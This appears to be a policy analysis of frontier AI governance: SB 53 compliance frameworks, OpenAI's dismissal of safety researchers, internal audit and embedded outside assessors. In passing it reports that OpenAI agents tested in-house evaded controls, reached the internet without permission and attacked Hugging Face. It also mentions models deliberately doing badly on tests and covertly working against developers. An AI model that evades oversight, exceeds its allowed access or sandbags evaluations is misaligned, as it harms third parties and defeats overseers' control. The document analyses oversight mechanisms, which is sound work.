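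Much else is missing from the governance section, which is six sentences long. OpenAI doesn't name a board that oversees compliance with SB 53, or say which executives own the risks, monitor them and provide assurance. The fuller version for the AI Office may name them. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how it makes launch decisions. California might argue that this reference makes the appendix legally binding, but OpenAI could reply that it designated only the newer document as its framework under SB 53.

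### A weaker copy of the Preparedness Framework?

Not For Private Gain calls the new document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and identifies four subjects on which it is weaker. The comparison looks like this:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI halts work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | No explicit duty to halt |
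| Outside testing | OpenAI will use it if the launch warrants it and good tests exist | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges its safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform the case for accepting a risk |
| In-house use | Covers major agents that only staff will use | Covers it "in some cases", for risks of evading oversight |

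The first difference matters most. OpenAI writes that a model whose remaining risks are acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that a model with unacceptable risks would not get approval, but OpenAI doesn't commit to stopping work on it. OpenAI does commit to not launching such a model until further safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks.

In Europe, the code partly fills the gap, because signatories promise not to continue developing a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. OpenAI could therefore have an obligation to the European Commission to pause development, even where California law doesn't clearly require it to.

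The difference on outside testing is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's earlier promise already depended on its own judgement. The reduction in the SAG's role is larger, because the newer framework doesn't give the group the job of determining whether a model is dangerous. A company that promises only to be informed by the group's recommendations could more easily ask for them late.

OpenAI's wording on in-house use seems narrower than SB 53's. The law requires companies to describe how they manage all catastrophic risks from using their own models in-house, "including" the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI's text covers only that risk, and only in some cases. Two months after OpenAI published the text, agents it was testing in-house evaded its controls and attacked Hugging Face.

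OpenAI's newer framework covers more kinds of harm than the Preparedness Framework but commits the company to less when a model is dangerous, so "watered-down" isn't quite fair to the whole document. The newer framework uses California's threshold for harm, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also adds harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, although OpenAI calls its work on this risk exploratory.

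### Whether penalties lead to weaker promises

Not For Private Gain's criticism points to a problem with SB 53 itself. The law punishes companies for breaking their commitments but sets almost no minimum for what they must commit to. Each additional commitment creates another way to break the law and brings no legal benefit, so a careful lawyer would advise deleting extra commitments or changing "will" to "may".

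The timing of OpenAI's decisions fits this account. In February, critics cited the Preparedness Framework in accusing the company of breaking SB 53, and in May, OpenAI designated a different document, with fewer firm commitments, as its legal framework. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has drawn similar criticism. But OpenAI needed a public summary for the European code anyway, so the February accusation may have had little influence on its decision. OpenAI also often used qualifiers such as "may" and "as appropriate" before any of these laws existed.

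Fear of the fines can't be the whole explanation, because the largest fine for one violation would equal roughly five minutes of the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027. A company planning a share offering probably worries more about a court finding that it broke a safety law, and about what people would learn from its emails during the case.

The law still allows companies to write stronger frameworks. METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary company that had to comply with the EU code and SB 53. The company continues developing a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and it treats hacking ability as dangerous once a model can solve, half the time, problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR added that it didn't consider the example good enough to make the risks acceptable. But the example is more definite than OpenAI's document,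 which defines a dangerous hacking model as one that offers "substantial capability uplift".

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that a narrow promise with penalties is better than a broad one without them. OpenAI can drop or reinterpret a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, and critics can only complain. If OpenAI breaks its promise under SB 53, the attorney general can sue.

This reply works well for launches. Both of OpenAI's frameworks forbid releasing a model without sufficient safeguards, and SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking that rule, where previously there was none. The penalty is small and "sufficient" is vague, but the public is better off than it was in 2025.

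The reply fails for research and in-house use, because a penalty is useless unless the company has made a definite promise. If OpenAI trained a Critical model next year and kept going without specifying safeguards, it would break the Preparedness Framework but perhaps not the document that California enforces. The newer framework does include a promise to run models in closed environments with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to outside networks. But OpenAI could say that it kept this promise before the Hugging Face attack and that the restrictions failed, because the promise described a practice and didn't guarantee a result.

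SB 53 still partly covers the Preparedness Framework, because the law's ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, not just to its official framework. If OpenAI publicly claimed to follow the Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it, the attorney general could sue over the statement. This would be harder to prove than a missed deadline, particularly when the company can call its own wording ambiguous. But the ban gives OpenAI a reason to keep its older promises accurate or withdraw them openly.

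A better remedy is to set minimum standards, so that companies can't reduce their legal risk by promising less. The EU code does this to some extent. A bill in the New York State Senate would go further by requiring the state's new office to write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to "prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A useful first standard would require companies to notify a named body before they launch a dangerous model or start using it widely in-house.

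In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher requirements might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI's motive matters less than whether it supports specific duties once lawmakers draft them. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December, according to Transformer.

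## How overseers learn of breaches: staff reports, internal audit and embedded assessors

California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, and directors can delay a launch, but someone must first tell them about the problem. Directors get most of their information from managers, who may not know about a problem or may not want to report it. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but there is no public evidence that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) at the time.

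Directors can also learn of breaches from staff reports, internal audits and embedded assessors, who are outside researchers working inside the company for weeks or months.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described Microsoft's unapproved test in India, said he gave up equity so he could speak freely, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After journalists published the terms, Sam Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from these promises.

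Employees who stayed at OpenAI also had no confidential way to give information to the lawyers who reviewed Altman's firing, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. If that is right, the lawyers may not have heard from the people who had the most to lose by talking. OpenAI announced its anonymous hotline only when the review was over.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism of the company over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted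 protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

### Where reports go now

OpenAI has since published its internal *Raising Concerns Policy*, which tells staff to speak up about anything that might break the law or company policy, or seriously endanger customers or society. The policy treats AI safety concerns separately from ordinary misconduct and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. AIWI, which campaigns for better whistleblowing policies at AI companies, called the expanded version the most comprehensive among the leading developers (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). AIWI had given OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version, so it was partly judging its own suggestions.

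AIWI and more than 35 other signatories have asked the leading developers to publish their policies. Once a policy is public, job applicants and outside experts can check it for flaws, such as a rule that sends complaints about a manager to that manager.

At Anthropic, an employee who thinks a launch broke the company's policy may be reporting the suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who helped approve the launch. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised that any agreement restricting criticism of the company would still let people raise safety concerns in public.

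Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI company employees who report concerns. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. They are protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

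Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must pass the reports to directors every quarter, so a manager can't legally withhold a serious warning from them indefinitely. But if a model is due to launch in ten days, directors may not see a warning until after the launch.

SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who finds an alarming test result may not qualify. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators or journalists among the people staff can safely report to. Contact with an evaluator soon caused trouble for three OpenAI employees.

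### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times.

Korbak and Balesni were known for their work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this way of seeing how models make decisions. In the summer of 2026, AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal urging companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni and others wrote a similar one inside OpenAI, and Balesni said he discussed it with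 a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about the subject, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He communicated with Greenblatt, whom METR had hired on contract to help, through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, a private messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't see enough.

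On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. They also asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

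Each researcher described a different reason for being fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being the source of the leak.

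OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there was a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It also said it had never fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

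OpenAI's account could be true. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and a company investigating a leak has good reason to worry when employees' messages to the suspected leaker have vanished. But OpenAI hasn't published anything that would let outsiders check its account, and disappearing messages are common in Silicon Valley, as Korbak pointed out. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI fired the three for their views, for carelessness or for something worse.

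The SSC is better placed to find out. The researchers addressed a letter to it on 8 October, and its members could read the investigators' file without making it public. There is no public sign so far that they have.

### What the dismissals mean for staff who talk to evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is easier to check.

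Such rules would matter even if OpenAI was right about all three. An employee might notice that the logs METR received are missing the worst day. If she tells METR, she might later learn that she used the wrong app or revealed too much about a model's design, whereas nothing happens to her if she keeps quiet. SB 53 protects her if she reports a serious danger to her manager or the attorney general, but does not clearly protect her if she tells METR. Korbak said that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns.

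OpenAI could remove much of this fear with a page listing the approved channels, the forbidden subjects and a person to ask when in doubt. It would also help to promise a warning first for honest mistakes. That should be easy, since OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Staff may also be nervous about going to the board. OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz, Aschenbrenner says this was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

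### The Three Lines Model

Staff reports depend on someone noticing a problem and being brave enough to raise it. Internal auditors look for problems on a schedule and report them as part of their job.

The usual way to fit auditors into a company is the Three Lines Model, which is especially popular in finance. At Larch, the invented company that was about to launch a risky model, it would work like this:

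- **First line:** the research and product teams build the model, install its filter and are responsible for the risk.
- **Second line:** safety specialists help those teams but also challenge them, for example by trying to get round the filter.
- **Third line:** internal auditors check whether everyone else is doing what the company's policies require, and report to the board.

Larch's auditors could find problems without testing the new model themselves. They might examine the last twelve releases and find that the product team had called five of them "updates", so nobody reviewed them. They might also find that the summaries for directors regularly left out how quickly testers had got past the filter. If the auditors told the directors in March, the board could fix both problems before a launch in June.

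Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that leading AI companies should set up such a function. Auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate view of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. They don't establish whether auditors would help with AI, since well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

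Schuett also lists three limits of internal audit. Audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the auditors have to be good enough to recognise a bad practice. The last limit seems the hardest to overcome at an AI company. An accountant can easily check whether someone signed a safety report, but few accountants could tell that a model had deliberately done badly on the test the report relies on. Schuett thinks internal audit may not be enough, but calls it an obvious first step.

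### How to build an audit team

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the practical choices. They divide the possible subjects of an audit into three levels:

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal a model's real abilities and filters block dangerous requests | Quickly | High |
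| Surrounding systems | Whether logs, access limits and monitoring work in daily use | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Whether launch approvals, warnings to senior staff and board oversight happen as promised | Slowly | Low |

Outside evaluators already do some auditing of the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of independent audits of companies' governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks, even though those audits are the cheapest. Such audits might also have been the most useful kind at OpenAI in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

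The paper favours a mixed audit team. A chief audit executive would work inside the company and bring in outside specialists, who would see only the sensitive material they needed. The auditors would need policies, incident records and staff interviews, and for some audits also test results, logs and code. A company worried about leaks could let them examine its most secret files in a secure room or for a limited time.

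The chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan and the board would approve it, which would make it harder for managers to steer auditors away from an embarrassing subject. But yearly audits alone would be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite figures indicating that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so more than three would launch between yearly audits. They recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. For example, a company might check its launch approvals once a year and its monitoring every few weeks.

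No major developer appears to disclose an internal audit team specifically responsible for catastrophic risk. Microsoft's general audit procedures come closest among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded. Large listed companies normally have internal auditors, so Google, Amazon and Meta could extend an existing team's work to AI safety. The assurance role in the EU's code of practice gives its signatories another reason to have AI safety audited internally.

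### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising President Trump that their companies would have both internal and external checks. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

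According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team would check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would check it too. An independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

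This is close to the Three Lines Model, and the fourth layer addresses that model's most important requirement, that bad news reaches directors without depending on the chief executive. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not enforceable in court. It doesn't appoint an auditor or specify how to test a model. A company could comply even if its internal team reported to the executive who approves launches.

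The idea of embedded assessors predates the accord. Anthropic had already promised to bring in independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and on 12 September Altman promised the same. Both promises go far beyond what the accord requires. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its programme in November, it cited the accord but not Altman's pledge.

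### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside testers have usually examined models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Late testing also reveals little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo benefits from this argument because it is one of the four organisations that OpenAI chose, but the July attack supports the argument.

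OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the arrangement on 16 November. The four assessors have very different jobs:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects which staff it may freely speak to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
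| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |

OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Assessors with this access could learn much more than testers who see only a finished model. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot's terms are "not comparable" to an employee's access.

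The limits on assessors' conversations with staff may matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive discussion. An employee worried about what happened to Korbak could hardly speak to Apollo confidentially under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

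Apollo has six people and four months, but limited access may be a bigger problem than time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Mowshowitz also noticed that none of the four will directly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could judge a test excellent without asking whether leadership ignored the result. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when it and OpenAI plan to conduct a longer assessment that includes how test results inform release decisions.

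### Money, jobs and the next invitation

Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but they also give OpenAI a chance to exclude a critic.

A board shouldn't treat Goodfire as an independent auditor, though Goodfire might still help OpenAI make its models safer. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. He thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

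Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard has serious gaps. Its employment check misses recent employees of the company being evaluated, its former consultants and people with job offers from it. An evaluator's donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may close some of these gaps.

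The hardest problem Bak-Coleman raises is future access. Evaluators want to be invited back, and an unflattering report might prevent that, which no disclosure form can fix. Anthropic gave METR more access after METR had criticised earlier risk reports, which is mildly reassuring. A better solution would be for the board committee to choose the assessors and decide whether they return, because the managers whose work is under review currently have too much say.

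### What assessors may publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of confidential information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, and OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to cut findings merely because they are unfavourable. Both can tell readers if restrictions weakened their conclusions. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined, so declining a request will at least embarrass OpenAI.

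Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes employees' testimony much less useful to the public.

OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is normal practice for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a published flaw before it is fixed. For other findings, a short fixed deadline would be better, so that OpenAI couldn't launch a model while a warning about it was still unpublished.

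### Whether assessors can reach the board

Transluce can go to the board directly, but it must first take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate them to executives and the SSC. If that isn't enough, it may raise its concerns with the committee itself. The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

The SSC's access to Transluce's results may be the most valuable part of the arrangement. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model of that kind caused most of the damage in July. The SSC, which has no known technical staff of its own, will be able to read those results and ask Transluce to explain them. The other three assessors may also be able to report to the committee, because OpenAI's protocols include a section on oversight and dispute resolution, but Transluce's published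 terms are the clearest. Under the accord, the committee should receive findings from all of OpenAI's independent evaluators.

Anthropic's counterpart is an agreement with METR, whose staff get "employee-like access" to offices, hardware and internal tools, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. So an Anthropic employee may talk to METR about anything that isn't forbidden, whereas an OpenAI employee who isn't on Apollo's list must involve the company first. Anthropic's rule is much better for finding problems that managers don't know about. It also gives staff some of the clarity that Korbak and his colleagues asked for.

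It is less clear whether METR can take a dispute to Anthropic's board or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The accord implies that an independent committee of the board should receive METR's findings. The trustees can already request outside reviews of risk reports, which gives them a way to get information that managers haven't selected. They would have an even better way if METR could call them whenever Anthropic refused to show it something.
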